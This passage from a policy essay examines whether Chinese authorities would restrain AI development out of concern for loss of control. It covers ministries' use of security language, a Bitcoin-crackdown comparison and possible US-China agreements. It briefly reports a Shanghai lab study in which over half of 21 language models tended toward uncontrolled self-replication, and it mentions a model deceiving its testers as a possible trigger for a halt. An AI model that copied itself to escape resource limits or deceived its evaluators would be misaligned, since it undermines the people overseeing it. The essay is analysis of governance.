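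These statements are much milder than a plan to fully automate AI research. Yao was describing a trend, and a model that keeps learning from its users may never design its successor. The plans also don't cross the Beijing red line, as long as people approve and assist each improvement. Developers discussed the risk at that meeting too. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said his biggest worry about a model acting on its own initiative was that it might do something it shouldn't, more than that it might say something it shouldn't.

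Chinese scientists have begun to measure this problem. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a cut in the resources they ran on. More than half tended towards uncontrolled self-replication. Researchers there and elsewhere also published a paper in September 2025 on how self-evolving agents can go wrong. Officials have not used such findings to limit self-improvement.

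### How one security phrase serves every ministry

When the leadership calls for AI to be safe and controllable, each agency acts on the part it already handles and can truthfully report that it has carried out the instruction. The foreign ministry treats the phrase as a reason for talks. The CAC can use it to justify more tests and registration, and the industry ministry can use it to justify paying for "independent and controllable" Chinese chips.

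No ministry gains from forgoing a training run. Treating AI as a matter of national security makes restraint harder to propose, because an official who wants less AI appears to want a weaker China. It also encourages secrecy, which keeps out the independent researchers most likely to notice a misbehaving model. Bessent's remark that an American lead is the best defence against Chinese models reflects similar reasoning in Washington, and a Chinese official could say the same about American models.

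### Does fear for the Party's rule lead to restraint?

A case outside AI lends some support to the claim that Beijing would choose restraint. China hosted more Bitcoin mining than any other country until 2021, when the government ordered a crackdown and the central bank declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. Officials cited financial risk, crime and wasted energy. Provincial authorities found and closed most of the mines, although some miners carried on in secret. Like a centre for training AI, a mine is a building full of specialised chips that uses a great deal of electricity. The crackdown showed that the Party will give up a leading position in a technology it distrusts, and that it can find large computing sites when it wants to.

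But the state had no use for Bitcoin, and the central bank was developing its own digital currency. No one in Beijing feared that American miners would grow strong enough to dictate terms to China. The chatbot delay was short, and no foreign rival gained from it. In these cases the Party held back when it expected to lose little. Leaders want AI for growth, policing and war, however, and they do fear an American lead. The cases therefore support a weaker claim than Musk's or Tegmark's, that fear for its rule leads the Party to hold back if rivals can't take advantage.

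Official worry clearly grew in 2026, as shown by Xi's July speech, the third TC260 framework and the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion. Talks, technical guidance and the drive for domestic chips all expanded in the same months, but Beijing announced no limit on training. This counts against the simple prediction that worry leads to restraint, although a few months is a short time for a government to reverse its industrial policy.

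No Chinese leader has publicly expressed fear of China's own AI, so the stronger prediction, that a leadership with that fear would stop building it, has not been properly tested. Leaders who did fear it would still have to choose between supervising the laboratories more closely and stopping them. They would probably try supervision first, because it is the Party's habit and would let growth continue. They would turn to a halt only if supervision visibly failed, for example after a Chinese system had caused serious damage at home. If such a failure spread quickly, they might not have enough time.

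### What would count as restraint

Restraint here would mean that a Chinese developer did less than it could have, because the system might escape control. Delaying a chatbot until it gives approved answers about Taiwan doesn't count, nor does training a smaller model because the chips never arrived.

The clearest case of restraint would be an order to halt or postpone a large training run after a model had deceived its testers, especially if regulators published the reason. A rule that people must understand and approve each step when AI helps to build its successor would come close, provided that outsiders could check compliance and the rule slowed at least one developer. A decision not to release a model openly because nobody could recall it afterwards would also come close.

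The minimum agreement with the United States would be an identical text, published by both governments, that defines an AI incident and sets out what each must do about its own incidents. A joint limit on training would be far stronger, but neither side could trust it without a way to check the other's data centres. Beijing could start with something smaller, such as letting foreign scientists repeat a safety test on a Chinese model at a Chinese site, without taking anything away.

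Restraint will be easier to recognise once China's shortage of computing power eases. While American export controls and limited chip production hold its laboratories back, slow progress can look like caution. If Beijing ordered a pause when Huawei could supply all the chips Chinese developers wanted, a shortage would no longer explain the slowdown.
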